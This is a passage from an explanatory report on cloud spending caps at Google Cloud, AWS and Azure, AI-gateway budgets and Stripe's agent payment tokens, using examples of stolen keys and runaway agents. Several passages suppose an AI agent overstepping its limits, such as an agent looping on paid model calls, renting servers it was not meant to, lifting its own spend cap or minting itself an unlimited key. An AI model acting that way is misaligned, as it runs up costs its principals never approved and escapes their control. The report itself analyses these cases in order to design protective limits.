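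During the preview, according to Google Cloud, a paused service stayed off until someone lifted the cap. Now a monthly reset restarts it on the first of the next month, even if nobody is watching the project. This helps a business whose staff forget to turn a service back on, but also a thief whose key still works. With a $500 cap, the thief could spend $500 plus the overshoot every month, or at least $6,000 a year. If the theft began on the last day of a month, the thief could spend the first $1,000 in two days.

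### What happens as spending reaches the cap

A customer creates a cap by choosing one project, one eligible service and an amount. The period is always a calendar month. Customers can't convert an ordinary budget into a cap, so those who already have a budget must delete it and create a cap.

Google emails the billing administrators and project owners when estimated spending passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. Customers can't change the percentages or recipients. At 100%, Google refuses new requests to that service in that project, but requests already in progress finish and add to the bill. Other services and projects continue as normal.

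Firebase warns that spend caps are not "hard caps", because Google may enforce them several minutes late. Once enforced, though, they block further use, and Firebase advises developers to prepare their apps for the errors that a paused service returns.

In *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, 武井 (2026), an engineer at the Japanese Google Cloud reseller G-gen, describes testing the caps in the week the public preview opened. The engineer set caps of ¥100, less than a dollar, on Agent Platform and Cloud Run, then ran a script that asked Agent Platform for a picture of a Japanese garden about every 18 seconds. Google returned 39 pictures and refused the 40th request, some time after spending had reached the cap. The engineer received only the 100% email and suspected that spending had risen too fast for the 50% and 80% warnings. This suggests that customers can't rely on those warnings when spending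 rises suddenly, which is when they most need them.

Agent Platform's error message made clear that the project had breached its spend cap, but Cloud Run's was misleading. When the engineer tried to launch another program on Cloud Run, the error message was that the program had failed to start in time, with no mention of the cap. The web console showed a warning, but an agent that read only the error message might spend hours rewriting a program that had nothing wrong with it.

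### Why the caps use list prices

Google can estimate a cost at list price as soon as it knows the usage, before settling discounts and credits. Nambi (2026) wrote in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services trigger "within minutes".

Because the cap counts usage at list price, Google can pause a service while the customer's real bill is still below the cap. If a company has negotiated a 20% discount on Gemini and sets a $500 cap, Google pauses the service when usage reaches $500 at list price, although the company owes only $400. To spend $500 after the discount, the company would have to set the cap at $625 ($500 / 0.8).

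Credits can widen the gap. A start-up with $1,000 of credit covering its Gemini usage would reach the same cap while owing nothing. The pause might surprise the founders, but it would stop a thief from using up the rest of the credit.

Customers may have trouble seeing why Google paused a service, because the estimated spending appears on the budget's progress bar but not in the cost reports, which update more slowly. The reports might still show $310 of spending on a service that Google paused at an estimated $500.

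According to Google Cloud, some services lack fast cost estimates, so their caps rely on actual costs, with the usual billing lag. The documentation doesn't list these services. Google's alerts for unusual spending use early cost estimates and cover all four services that customers can cap. This suggests that the four have fast estimates, but Nambi promises enforcement within minutes only for AI services. If Cloud Run's cap relied on ordinary billing data, it could take effect a day late.

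### What a cap leaves out

Counts of the eligible services differ because Google sells some of them under more than one name. Google Cloud lists four, while Aleinikov counts six by adding two Firebase products that run on services already in Google Cloud's list. The table shows how the names match.

| Service with a cap | What it does | Firebase products that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Answers requests to Gemini models | Firebase AI Logic |
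| Agent Platform | Runs AI models and agents, including Gemini | Firebase AI Logic |
| Cloud Run | Hosts apps | Firebase App Hosting |
| Cloud Run functions | Runs short programs on demand | Cloud Functions for Firebase, Firebase Extensions |

Google Cloud offers Gemini through two services, the Gemini API and Agent Platform, and each needs its own cap. If a company caps only the Gemini API, a thief or agent with access to both could still run up an unlimited bill through Agent Platform.

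Most of what a traditional cloud customer rents has no cap. Aleinikov's list of uncapped services includes Compute Engine (Google's rented servers), the Cloud SQL and BigQuery databases, and outgoing network traffic. An agent that rented five large servers on Google Cloud, as the DN42 agent did on AWS, would not trigger any cap. Google says it will extend caps to more services but hasn't published a schedule.

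The caps also don't cover subscriptions. Some customers make a long-term commitment to use a certain amount of a service in return for a discount. When a cap takes effect, Google pauses the usage that this commitment covers but keeps charging the fixed fee. A company that had committed to $30 a day and reached its cap with ten days left in the month would pay $300 for capacity it couldn't use.

A cap also can't cover several projects or services together, which is a problem for large organizations. A company with 50 projects that each use all four eligible services would need 200 caps. At $500 each, they would allow $100,000 of spending a month, not counting overshoot. To limit the total to $20,000, the company would have to set the caps at an average of $100, which might shut down a busy app while the budgets of idle projects went unused. The API makes it easier to create 200 caps, but it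 can't combine them into one. An agent with permission to create projects and connect them to the billing account could also start a new project with no cap.

Google excludes customers who buy through resellers from its spend caps. The owner of the 2018 Maps key, whose reseller demanded payment for a thief's usage, would not qualify. In the G-gen test, the caps still worked on a reseller's account, including the emails and the pause. 武井 nevertheless advised such customers not to rely on the caps for live services, because Google could enforce the exclusion without notice.

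### One bad day in a project with a $500 cap

Suppose a company gives an agent a project with a $500 monthly cap on the Gemini API. At midnight on the first of the month, the agent launches a server that costs $20 an hour and a database that costs $5 an hour. It then gets stuck in a loop and spends $300 an hour on Gemini.

Gemini spending reaches $500 at 1:40 a.m. If Google takes 10 minutes to enforce the cap, the agent spends another $50 before its requests start to fail at 1:50. If requests still in progress add $5, the Gemini bill stays at $555 for the rest of the month, while the server and database keep costing $25 an hour.

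| Part of the bill | First day without a cap | First day with the cap | 30 days with the cap, if nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | $7,200 | $555 | $555 |
| Server | $480 | $480 | $14,400 |
| Database | $120 | $120 | $3,600 |
| Total | $7,800 | $1,155 | $18,555 |

On the first day, the cap reduces the bill by 85%, but over the month, the server and database make up 97% of the bill. The cap limits only Gemini spending, but after reading the 100% email, the company might assume that Google had stopped the problem.

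If the agent runs on the Gemini API in this project, the pause stops it too. It can no longer launch servers or delete the ones it has already launched, so a person or another program has to delete them.

The old method of disconnecting billing could serve as a second limit here. The company could set it to act when the whole project passes $1,500, which would happen after about 38 hours. A further 24-hour delay would cost $600, bringing the total to about $2,100. That delay is tolerable at $25 an hour, but it would have been ruinous at the agent's original rate. The company would have to accept losing everything in the project, so this method suits a test project much better than a live shop.

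Aleinikov recommends combining the caps with quotas, a maximum number of running copies on Cloud Run, and alerts for the services that have no cap, and suggests setting a cap at 80–90% of what the customer can afford. For a customer who can afford $500, that leaves $50 to $100 to cover charges during the delay. The thief who used the Mexican company's key would have spent that in under four minutes.

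### Lifting a cap, and losing it

A customer can restart a paused service before the end of the month by clicking "Lift spend cap". Google warns that the service may take up to an hour to recover fully, although in the G-gen test it came back soon after the cap was lifted.

A customer can lift the cap with one click, after which it doesn't trigger again that month unless the customer raises its amount. The month's spending already exceeds the old amount, so a cap that stayed active would immediately pause the service again. If a shop reaches its cap on the 3rd and the owner lifts it to serve waiting customers without raising its amount, a thief who steals the key on the 20th can spend without any cap.

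To restore the protection, the owner has to lift the cap, wait until the console shows that it is lifted, and then enter a higher amount. In Firebase's example, a customer with a $10 cap has spent $11 because of the delay, so raising the cap to $20 leaves $9 for the rest of the month. In the bad-day example, the company has already spent $555, so a new cap of $600 would leave $45, while one of $550 would pause Gemini again at once.

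The company should also stop the agent before lifting the cap. Otherwise the loop can resume and cost $50 every 10 minutes while the owner waits to enter the new amount.

Billing administrators and project owners can lift a cap. A project editor can do so only with a cost-management role on the billing account as well. An agent with only the editor role therefore can't lift its own cap, although that role is enough to change a cap in AI Studio. An agent that owns its project can lift the cap as easily as a person can.

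Google also deletes all of a project's caps and restarts any paused services when the project moves to another billing account. An accountant who moves projects to tidy the bookkeeping could trigger this by accident, and would have to create every cap again on the new account.

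## AWS spend limits and the Azure spending limit: stopping what is already running

A provider can cap spending on an AI model by refusing new requests, but a server that is already running keeps adding charges until the provider shuts it down. After the shutdown, the attached disk still costs money until someone deletes it and any data on it.

For years, AWS offered customers only partial ways to stop servers that were already running. In September 2026 it announced a spend limit that pauses a whole project. Microsoft's Azure has an older spending limit, but only for accounts that come with credit.

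### Budget actions and the Budget Controls tool

An AWS budget action can block new resources or stop particular servers and databases. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, AWS runs the action automatically or after someone approves it. Customers can set it to respond to actual or forecast spending.

The customer has to choose those servers in advance, so the action won't stop a server that an agent launches later. It also can't stop servers in another account, although a company's main account can forbid new launches in an agent's account. A company that gives each agent its own account therefore has to set up the shutdown inside that account, where an agent with full access could remove it.

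In *how to add a total monthly spend limit in 2023*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer asked for a real limit because there might be nobody free to act on an alert. Another participant suggested budget actions and advised testing them first, since they could prevent a busy website from adding servers.

In September 2024 AWS released Budget Controls, an open-source tool for customers new to AWS. It sends an email at 80% of the budget. At 90%, it sends a reminder about resources tagged "Inform", shuts down those tagged "Stop", and permanently deletes those tagged "Terminate".

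The tool gives new resources the Inform tag by default. If the DN42 operator had installed it and left the tags unchanged, it would have tagged the agent's servers and sent emails about them, but the servers would have kept running.

Changing the tags to Stop gives more protection, but AWS lists several gaps. The tool covers one region of one account. It first handled only servers, and an update added some databases, AI development tools and OpenSearch clusters, which run search engines. Storage, networking and unsupported services may continue to incur charges. OpenSearch clusters can't be stopped, only deleted, so a Stop tag on one only sends a message. The tool also acts at most once a month unless the customer raises the budget, so it wouldn't stop anything an agent launched after the first shutdown.

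### A monthly limit for a whole project

AWS announced its spend limit on September 16, 2026, as part of a new way for developers to set up and manage projects. In the announcement, AWS promises that a project will pause when its usage reaches the limit (quoted in Willison, 2026, *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). Unlike Google's caps, which leave servers and databases running, the AWS limit stops everything in the project.

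Customers need a paid plan and can set spend limits on at most ten projects. AWS designed the feature for experiments, learning and testing, and considers it suitable for live services only if the customer can accept a brief pause.

The customer can accept AWS's recommended limit or enter another amount. The minimum is $20 or AWS's "conservative estimate" of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. The estimate accounts for spending so far that month, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. AWS says the minimum makes normal variations in usage unlikely to trigger a pause.

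This rule makes it hard to set a low limit just after an accident. While the DN42 agent's five servers were running, likely spending would have been in the thousands of dollars, so the operator would have had to shut them down before AWS accepted a $50 limit. Even then, the previous month's spending can set the minimum. If the feature had existed in May 2026, the operator might have had to wait until July for a $50 limit, because June's minimum would have been based on May's $6,531 bill.

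The AWS limit applies before tax, so with a 20% tax a $300 limit allows a bill of $360. AWS also leaves credits out of the calculation, so a project could apparently reach its limit while credits covered the whole bill.

AWS can check some purchases before they happen. For example, buying a web domain fails if its price would take the project past its limit. AWS knows a domain's fixed price in advance, but the cost of a server depends on how long it will run.

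### Controls that start a week early

AWS warns the customer when actual costs reach 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and when it forecasts that the project will reach the limit within ten days. The customer can also turn on any of three early controls, which use the same kind of forecast.

Suppose a project has a $300 limit and spends a steady $15 a day. The table shows what would happen with all three controls on, ignoring delays in the cost data.

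| Day | Spent so far | What AWS does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 | Sends the 50% warning and the ten-day warning |
| 13 | $195 | Stops new resources from launching |
| 15 | $225 | Sends the 75% warning and pauses idle resources |
| 16 | $240 | Pauses the most expensive active resources |
| 18 | $270 | Sends the 90% warning, if spending hasn't slowed |
| 20 | $300 | Pauses the project, if spending hasn't slowed |

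The last of the early controls acts when spending reaches 80% of the limit, so a customer who expects to use the full $300 should leave it off.

AWS counts an ordinary server as idle if, over the past 14 days, its processor use has stayed below 5% and it has moved less than 5 MB of data a day. A database is idle if it has had no connections and little other activity in that time. This test works well for servers forgotten months ago. The DN42 agent's servers may have had little to do, since they hadn't joined the network, but they probably wouldn't have qualified because they were only a day old.

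The early controls are much less useful when spending jumps. At the DN42 average of $272 an hour, a project would reach a $300 limit in 66 minutes, leaving no time for a week of gradual restrictions.

AWS doesn't publish a figure for how quickly a spend limit takes effect. It describes spend limits as a type of AWS Budgets and promises to refresh the data behind Budgets only once a day. If spend limits use the same data, a runaway agent could spend many times the limit before AWS paused the project.

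AWS applies broad restrictions as a project nears its limit. The policies listed in *Managed policies for your organization* block new servers, load balancers, functions and CloudFormation sets, which covers everything the DN42 agent is known to have deployed. They also stop anyone from restarting a stopped server or database. Other policies block calls to Bedrock models and Lambda functions, so an agent stuck in a loop would get refusals instead of more paid answers. The policies don't block uploads to S3, Amazon's file storage, so those could keep adding to the bill until the project pauses.

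### What AWS does when it "pauses" a resource

AWS uses the word "pause" for several different things. Its instructions give details for the early control that targets the most expensive resources.

| Resource | What AWS does | What still costs money | What the customer must do to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 server | Copies its disks, then deletes the server | The saved copies | Launch a new server from the copies |
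| RDS database | Stops it | Storage and reserved disk speed | Start it again |
| Lambda function | Turns off its triggers and removes any reserved capacity | No charges for running it | Turn the triggers back on and reserve the capacity again |
| Reserved capacity for a Bedrock model | Deletes it | No charges for the capacity | Buy new capacity, and retrain the model if it was a custom one |

Pausing a server therefore means deleting it. The saved copies contain the data on its attached disks but not the data in memory. If a calculation had run for three days without saving its results, the customer would have to start it again. AWS also releases the server's fixed internet address, so a website whose domain points to that address would stay offline even after the customer launched a new server, until someone updated the domain.

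A stopped database keeps its data and settings, but Amazon's database service automatically restarts it after seven days. AWS stops it again if the project is still at risk of reaching its limit.

The greatest loss can come from a customized AI model. Some Bedrock customers train their own version of a model and reserve capacity to run it. AWS charges for this capacity, used or not, until it is deleted. When AWS deletes the capacity, it also deletes the custom model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The training data remains in S3, but the customer has to pay to train the model again.

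This could cost more than the overspending would have. In a project with a $1,000 limit, the control might destroy a model that cost $2,000 to train. Customers with a custom model should leave this control off, or at least keep the model in a separate project from their experiments.

AWS can also select resources from SageMaker, its service for building and running AI models. AWS doesn't explain how it pauses them, though one of its policies blocks requests to models running on SageMaker.

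### The final pause and the 90-day deadline

When usage reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project, stops all its resources and preserves the data. AWS doesn't say what happens to each service at this limit, so it isn't clear whether it deletes servers, as it does under the early control, or only switches them off. To restart the project, AWS tells the owner to raise the limit, and the owner may then need to restart some resources by hand.

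If the owner takes no action within 90 days of the pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. A student whose project paused on June 10 would have until September 8, and could miss the deadline by ignoring email over the summer. AWS doesn't explain the deadline, but a likely reason is that storing the data costs AWS money that it can't charge to a project already at its limit.

The announcement and the instructions differ on how long the pause lasts. The announcement describes a project as "paused for that month", which suggests that it restarts the next month. But according to the instructions, the owner should raise the limit, and a 90-day deadline makes sense only if a pause can last longer than a month. Owners should therefore assume that they have to raise the limit to restart a paused project.

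AWS also seems to absorb the cost of usage beyond the limit, as the Good Tech Things essay had proposed, whereas Google bills customers for it. AWS doesn't state this outright in its instructions, but it calls the limit "the most you'll pay per month" and mentions "usage that was not charged" in its rules for restarting a project.

Suppose an agent spends $272 an hour in a project with a $300 limit, and AWS pauses the project ten hours after spending reaches the limit. The overshoot is $2,720, but the customer would apparently owe only $300 plus tax. To restart the project that month, the customer would need a new limit of at least $3,020, because the minimum includes the uncharged usage. AWS doesn't say whether it would then bill the $2,720, so restarting the project could mean paying for the overshoot.

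### Who has the limit, and who can remove it

According to AWS's instructions, only a limited number of customers can use the new system. Willison repeated this on October 3, as did Heaton (2026) in *A billing alert is not a spending limit* on October 12. Convective, a US consultancy, still wrote in *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* on December 4 that AWS doesn't offer a hard limit. Convective may not have noticed the new system, so this is weak evidence about who has it. But a customer can't assume that an ordinary AWS account includes it.

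Everyone with access to a project can see its limit, but only the project's owner can change or remove it. Changes take effect immediately. Once the owner removes a limit, AWS stops monitoring the project's costs and drops the early controls. The limit is therefore much safer if the agent working in the project isn't its owner.

AWS's policies add some protection. Each project appears to be an account in an organization that AWS manages, and one policy stops anyone working in the project from taking it out of that organization. Another blocks billing actions, but AWS removes it if the customer turns on "advanced features". Neither policy blocks changes to AWS Budgets, which spend limits are part of, and AWS doesn't say whether someone could alter a spend limit through AWS Budgets.

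On December 1, 2026, AWS announced a faster control that covers only AI models. Amazon Bedrock Gateway lets administrators set a dollar limit for each user or group. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026), a news story for IT Pro, notes that a company might give researchers a higher limit than accountants. The gateway checks the budget before a request reaches the model, according to PR Newswire's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, so it shouldn't need to wait for the daily billing data.

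Faisal (2026) adds in *AWS re:Invent* that each response shows the remaining budget. An agent could use that figure to finish its most important work before the money runs out. The gateway is still in a gated preview, so customers need AWS's permission to use it.

A $100 limit in the gateway might have prevented nearly all of the $14,000 Bedrock theft, if the stolen keys gave no other access to the models. It would not have affected the DN42 agent's servers.

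### Azure's limit for accounts with credit

Azure's spending limit applies to subscriptions that include credit, such as free trials and the accounts with monthly credit that Microsoft gives to subscribers of Visual Studio, its software for developers. The limit is on by default and equals the amount of credit. Customers can remove it but can't change the amount, so someone with $200 of credit can't set the limit to $100 or $500.

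When the credit runs out, Azure disables the customer's services for the rest of the billing period. It shuts down virtual machines (rented servers) and releases their hardware, so the hourly charges stop. Stored data becomes read-only. Azure reactivates subscriptions that include new credit each month at the start of the next period, and the customer can then deploy the services again.

Azure's spending limit doesn't cover some products that other companies sell through the Azure marketplace. These products don't accept the credit, and the customer pays for them separately.

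Azure's pay-as-you-go customers don't get the spending limit. They can set a budget that triggers a program to shut down their virtual machines, but they have to set up the program themselves, and it may act two days late. Willison and Heaton both named AWS and Google when they described the new hard caps in October 2026, but neither mentioned a cap from Microsoft.

Azure's limit shows that a large provider can shut down running servers when an account reaches a set amount. Microsoft does this where it might otherwise have trouble collecting the excess, since a customer on a free trial hasn't agreed to pay for more. Pay-as-you-go customers have agreed to pay, so they owe the excess. A less cynical explanation is that people mostly use free credit to learn and experiment, so a shutdown does less harm than it would to a shop.

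### Should a cap be on by default?

Willison wants nearly every pay-per-use service to start with a hard cap, which customers could remove by ticking a box to accept responsibility for any further charges. Willison argues that coding agents have made it very easy to set up software that uses paid services, and that an email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep. Some people have told Willison they won't use AWS for personal projects because they fear a runaway service could bankrupt them.

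The main objection to a cap is that it can take a live business offline. Willison expects most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but offers no data.

Heaton, who runs a British technology consultancy, calls a cap "a choice between two failures" and recommends making that choice separately for each service. A prototype should stop at the cap, but a live shop on its busiest day probably shouldn't. Convective makes a similar distinction for its clients. It blocks new resources automatically in test accounts but requires a person's approval in live ones, because "a cost alert that shuts down production is just a different outage".

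An opt-out deals with much of this objection, since a shop that must stay online can remove the cap. It doesn't help a shop whose owner first learns about the cap when the website goes down, but that owner hasn't made a choice under the present system either. Heaton thinks most businesses have never decided which services should stop and which must stay up, so everything keeps running, including services nobody watches.

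For customers who never look at the settings, the default determines whether a fault leads to a large bill or an outage. Most small customers would survive the outage more easily.

A model API can refuse requests and resume later with nothing lost, but a default cap that deleted servers or custom models would be much harder to defend. AWS leaves that control off unless the customer selects it. A provider could choose a milder default that blocks new launches and model requests but leaves existing servers alone.

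A default cap also needs an amount. AWS already recommends one based on a project's usage. To leave plenty of room for growth, a provider could set the default at, say, ten times a customer's normal monthly spending. Prentus, whose Google bill had never passed $50 a month, would then have had a cap of about $500, which would have prevented most of the $10,138 in charges if Google had enforced it within minutes. New customers have no usage history, so the provider would have to choose a starting amount for them.

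As with any cap, the opt-out also has to require more than the credential that creates the charges.

### How the law limits mobile phone bills

Phone companies also bill customers after use, and travellers used to come home to very large bills for mobile data. EU law has required a default cut-off for roaming data since 2010. The current roaming regulation, from 2022, caps the default limit at €50 a month before VAT. The phone company must warn the customer at 80% of the limit and, at the limit, send a message explaining how to continue and what more data would cost. If the customer doesn't respond as the message asks, the company must immediately stop providing the data and charging for it.

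This is close to what Willison proposes for cloud services. Customers who do nothing are protected, and those who want to keep spending have to say so. That choice also comes with a price when they make it.

UK law requires phone companies to offer customers a limit on their bill, but doesn't impose one by default. The Digital Economy Act 2017 added this duty to the Communications Act 2003. Customers choose the amount and can change or remove it later. The company can exceed the limit only if the customer agrees after being notified. AWS's spend limit works more like the UK system, because the customer has to ask for it, while Azure's limit on free credit is closer to the European system.

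Neither law covers cloud servers, where a cut-off does more damage than it does on a phone. A traveller who loses mobile data keeps everything stored on the phone and can usually find Wi-Fi. A company that loses its servers may be unable to serve customers, and under AWS's rules it could lose its data after 90 days.

The EU regulation also exempts a phone company from enforcing the limit when its customer travels outside the EU and the foreign network doesn't let the company monitor usage in real time. The company must then tell the customer on arrival that the guarantee doesn't apply. An equivalent rule for cloud providers would require them to tell a customer who is about to set a cap which services the cap might stop a day late.

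## Whether an agent's card budget covers the cloud bill

Suppose a company gives an agent a virtual card with a $100 monthly limit, along with an access key to the company's cloud account. The company may believe that the agent can now spend $100. The argument that it can spend far more has three premises:

1. A card issuer checks the card's limit only when a merchant asks it to authorize a charge.
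2. A cloud provider accepts requests from anyone with a valid credential, without asking the card issuer first.
3. The provider later charges whoever pays for the billing account, which is usually the organization and not the agent.

If all three premises are true, the agent's card budget does not limit its cloud use. They are true of an ordinary postpaid account that an organization pays by invoice. With other accounts, each premise has exceptions, and in some of those cases the card limit does restrict what the agent can use.

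### Testing the premises

A merchant can request authorization on a card before the customer owes anything. Alchemy, which sells access to blockchain data, places a $5 hold on a new card to verify it, according to its *Why did I get my account suspended?* The hold isn't a payment, and Alchemy invoices actual usage after the end of the month. An agent whose card had only $5 left could pass this check and then use hundreds of dollars' worth of the service, unless the account had a low usage cap.

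A provider that charges the card when the balance reaches a threshold may request authorization several times during one incident. The owner of the Brazilian tire shop later posted a timeline in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. Google charged the card R$2,000, then R$5,000, R$10,000 and R$20,000, all within 31 minutes. The next charge failed because the card had reached its limit. That held the payments to R$37,000, or about $7,500, but another $6,500 in charges was still pending. Declining a charge doesn't force Google to refuse the thief's requests.

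The second premise is true of most services that bill by use. It is false for purchases with a price known in advance, such as a monthly subscription, because the provider can charge the card before delivering anything. It also makes little difference when the provider checks a prepaid balance before accepting each request. The provider still doesn't contact the card issuer, but if the agent's card paid for that balance, the issuer already applied the card's limit when the balance was bought.

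The third premise is false if the agent's own card pays for the billing account. The charges then count against the card's limit, but only after the agent has used the service.

### One agent under five arrangements

Suppose the agent uses $30 of cloud services an hour and somebody stops it after 24 hours, so it can use at most $720 worth. Its card has a $100 limit and no charges yet. The example leaves out tax, discounts and quotas, and assumes that all charges stop when the provider cuts off service.

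On the postpaid account, the provider tries to charge the full amount to the agent's card in a single payment after the run. The agent's card buys the first $100 of prepaid credit, and the provider updates the balance instantly. The cap takes effect 10 minutes late, and no unfinished requests add to the bill.

| Arrangement | How long the agent keeps going | Charged to the agent's card | Cost of what it uses |
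|---|---|---|---|
| Organization pays by monthly invoice | 24 hours | $0 | $720, which the organization owes |
| Postpaid account with the agent's card | 24 hours | $0, because the issuer declines a $720 charge | $720, still owed |
| $100 of prepaid credit, no auto-reload | 3 hours 20 minutes | $100 | $100 |
| $100 of prepaid credit, auto-reload on a company card | 24 hours | $100 | $720 |
| Organization's invoice, with a $100 hard cap | 3 hours 30 minutes | $0 | About $105 |

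In the three postpaid arrangements, the card's limit does not affect how much the agent uses. A manager who watched only the card statement would see $0 whether the agent had used nothing, $105 or $720.

With prepaid credit the card limit does matter, because each purchase has to go through before the agent can use the credit. Suppose the initial credit purchase used up the $100 limit on the agent's card, and auto-reload buys another $50 of credit whenever the balance drops below $10. If auto-reload charged the company card, it would make 13 purchases over the day, totaling $650, and the agent would use $720 of credit, with $30 left over. If it charged the agent's card, the first reload would fail and the agent would stop at $100.

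A card budget most clearly covers an agent's use when the service runs on prepaid credit that only the agent's card can refill. This kind of credit is mostly available for AI models, not for servers.

If nobody stopped the agent for a 30-day month, the invoice would reach $21,600, while the prepaid agent would still have used $100 and the capped one about $105. The capped figure assumes that the provider has a cap for the service. If the $30 an hour came from a server on Google Cloud, where caps don't cover rented servers, the organization would owe $720 after a day even with a cap in place.

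### After a declined charge

A real provider may charge the agent's card before the run ends. AWS bills monthly, but under its Customer Agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, it can bill more often if it suspects fraud or thinks a customer may not pay. Google Cloud charges many customers when they reach a threshold it sets, and it doesn't notify them when it raises that threshold.

Suppose the threshold starts at $100. Google's first charge, after 3 hours and 20 minutes, would just fit within the card's limit. If Google then raised the threshold to $200, it would next charge the card after ten hours, when the agent's total usage reached $300. The issuer would decline the charge. According to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, Google might then stop the customer's services until it can process the payment. If Google did so immediately, the company would have paid $100 and still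 owe $200. If Google left the services running, the agent would finish its day and the company would owe $620.

The provider may also have another card to charge. If AWS has trouble with a customer's default payment method, it can charge any other valid one on the account. AWS clarified this rule in February 2025. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, describes the same practice in *Late Payments*. A company that makes the agent's $100 card the default but keeps its own card as a backup could therefore pay the whole $720.

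If no card works, the customer still owes the money. The AWS agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, except where AWS's breach caused it. AWS can charge interest of 1.5% a month on late payments, which would add $10.80 to a $720 debt after one month.

The agreement also limits how much either side can owe the other, generally to what the customer paid for the services involved over the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to fees for using AWS. The agency in the Bedrock theft normally paid AWS up to $15 a month, so for most claims AWS could owe it at most $180, a year's worth of payments. The agency could still owe the full $14,000.

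Google similarly requires customers who pay by card to pay all fees at the end of the billing period or whenever it charges them, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a database of company terms. When Google suspends a compromised account, it bills for everything used until the services have fully shut down. A customer can ask the bank to reverse a charge, but if the bank agrees and Google doesn't, Google Cloud treats the amount as an overdue balance.

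A declined charge may not stop the servers. DigitalOcean first prevents the customer from creating new resources and leaves the existing ones running. It suspends the account only if the balance stays unpaid.

When AWS suspends an account, the customer loses access. But according to an older answer on the AWS support forum, in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, AWS doesn't immediately shut down running servers, and charges keep accruing. Under current AWS guidance, neither the customer nor AWS support staff can delete resources in a suspended account. The customer has 30 days to pay and reinstate the account before AWS closes it. Sixty days after closing it, AWS makes the closure permanent and deletes the account's contents.

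Under the agreement, AWS may choose not to bill for the period after a suspension unless the customer reinstates the account. A company that reinstated its account to recover its data might therefore have to pay for servers it could not turn off during the suspension. If the servers for the $30-an-hour workload kept running through a ten-day suspension, they could add $7,200 to the original $720.

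An agent can't owe money, so the debt falls on whoever accepted the provider's terms. Putting the agent in a separate account still keeps the company's own website and data online if the provider suspends that account for non-payment.

### Budgets that count use instead of payments

Some gateways for AI models now also let a company attach the $100 limit to the agent's API key, so that the limit applies before each request goes through. In July 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, extended the budgets on its gateway from individual keys to whole projects and teams (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets*, 2026). Once a budget runs out, the gateway rejects requests until the budget resets or somebody raises it.

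The gateway blocks a request if any budget that covers it has run out. Suppose a company gives each of ten agents a key with a $100 budget and sets a $500 budget for the project they share. One faulty agent can spend about $100. If all ten malfunction at once, the gateway stops them at about $500 in total, not $1,000. Spending can still slightly exceed a budget, as it can with the model providers' own caps.

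The company can also set a default budget for every new key. Without one, an agent that can create keys could give itself a key with no limit. Even with a $100 default, each new key would add another $100, so the project budget has to limit the total.

Total spending also depends on how often the budget resets. A loop that costs $30 an hour would use up a $100 daily budget every day, which adds up to $3,000 over a 30-day month. Vercel's customers can instead choose a budget that never resets, which suits an agent with a single job.

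By default, Vercel's budgets don't count requests made with the customer's own provider keys. If a company connects its existing OpenAI account to the gateway, the agent could run up $720 on that account while its $100 gateway budget still showed $0, just as the card statement shows $0 when the organization pays by invoice. The company would have to change the default or also set a limit at OpenAI.

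Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites and apps, offers spend limits on its AI gateway in an open beta. Customers can have the gateway switch to a fallback model at the limit so that engineers can keep working. If the fallback model also costs money, the switch slows spending but doesn't stop it. In the example, an agent that switched at $100 from a model costing $30 an hour to one costing $3 an hour would spend another $62 by the end of the day.

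Like other gateway controls, these budgets don't limit an agent that can rent servers directly.

### Accounts that agents open themselves

Some companies now let agents open accounts at cloud providers under a payment limit. According to Cloudflare (2026), agents have been able to create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a web domain and receive a credential for running apps since April 30, 2026. A person has to accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method if there isn't one, but the agent can do the rest.

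The agent pays through Stripe Projects, a service from the payments company Stripe. Stripe keeps the card number from the agent and gives the provider a Shared Payment Token, a credential that lets the provider charge the customer's card up to a monthly limit. Cloudflare says the default limit is $100 a month per provider, while *Stripe Projects*, a guide from Kernel, a company that rents out web browsers for agents, says it is often $50.

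Stripe enforces the limit separately for each provider, although it looks like a card budget for the whole project. With a $100 limit and three providers, an agent can spend up to $300 a month. Stripe lists more than 60 providers, so an agent with accounts at 60 of them could spend up to $6,000 a month. To keep the total at $100, the customer has to set individual provider limits that add up to $100.

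The token works well for purchases with a fixed price. Prisma, which runs databases, checks the price of a plan against the token's limit before upgrading a customer. If the limit is too low, Prisma rejects the upgrade and nothing changes (Lahtinen, 2026, *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*). An agent with a $100 limit could buy the $49 plan but not the $129 one. The free plan has hard limits on use, so it can't produce a bill.

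Usage beyond a plan's allowance is harder to control because the provider charges for it later. Lahtinen writes that these charges count against the same limit, so total spending can't exceed it. The limit does cap payments, but Lahtinen doesn't explain whether the database stops answering queries when the limit is reached.

Stripe refuses the charge if an invoice exceeds the limit, according to *Shared Payment Tokens*, a guide from Orb, which handles billing for software businesses. Unlike AWS, Orb doesn't try the customer's ordinary card next, because that would bypass the limit. But the customer has already used the service by the time the invoice arrives, and the seller has to decide whether to keep providing it.

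If a provider that bills this way let the agent run for 24 hours, the result would be similar to that for the postpaid account with the agent's card. Stripe would refuse the $720 charge, and the provider's terms would determine whether the customer still owed the money. Under Stripe's developer terms, users are direct customers of each provider and are responsible for everything their agents buy. This includes purchases that exceed the agent's authority or result from a bug or hallucination, unless Stripe's own technical error caused them.

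Stripe Projects improves on giving an agent an ordinary company card because the provider never sees the card number and the default limit is low. It puts part of the cloud bill under a payment limit, but for services billed by use, that limit caps usage only if the provider stops service when it is reached.

### Computing power that the agent already has

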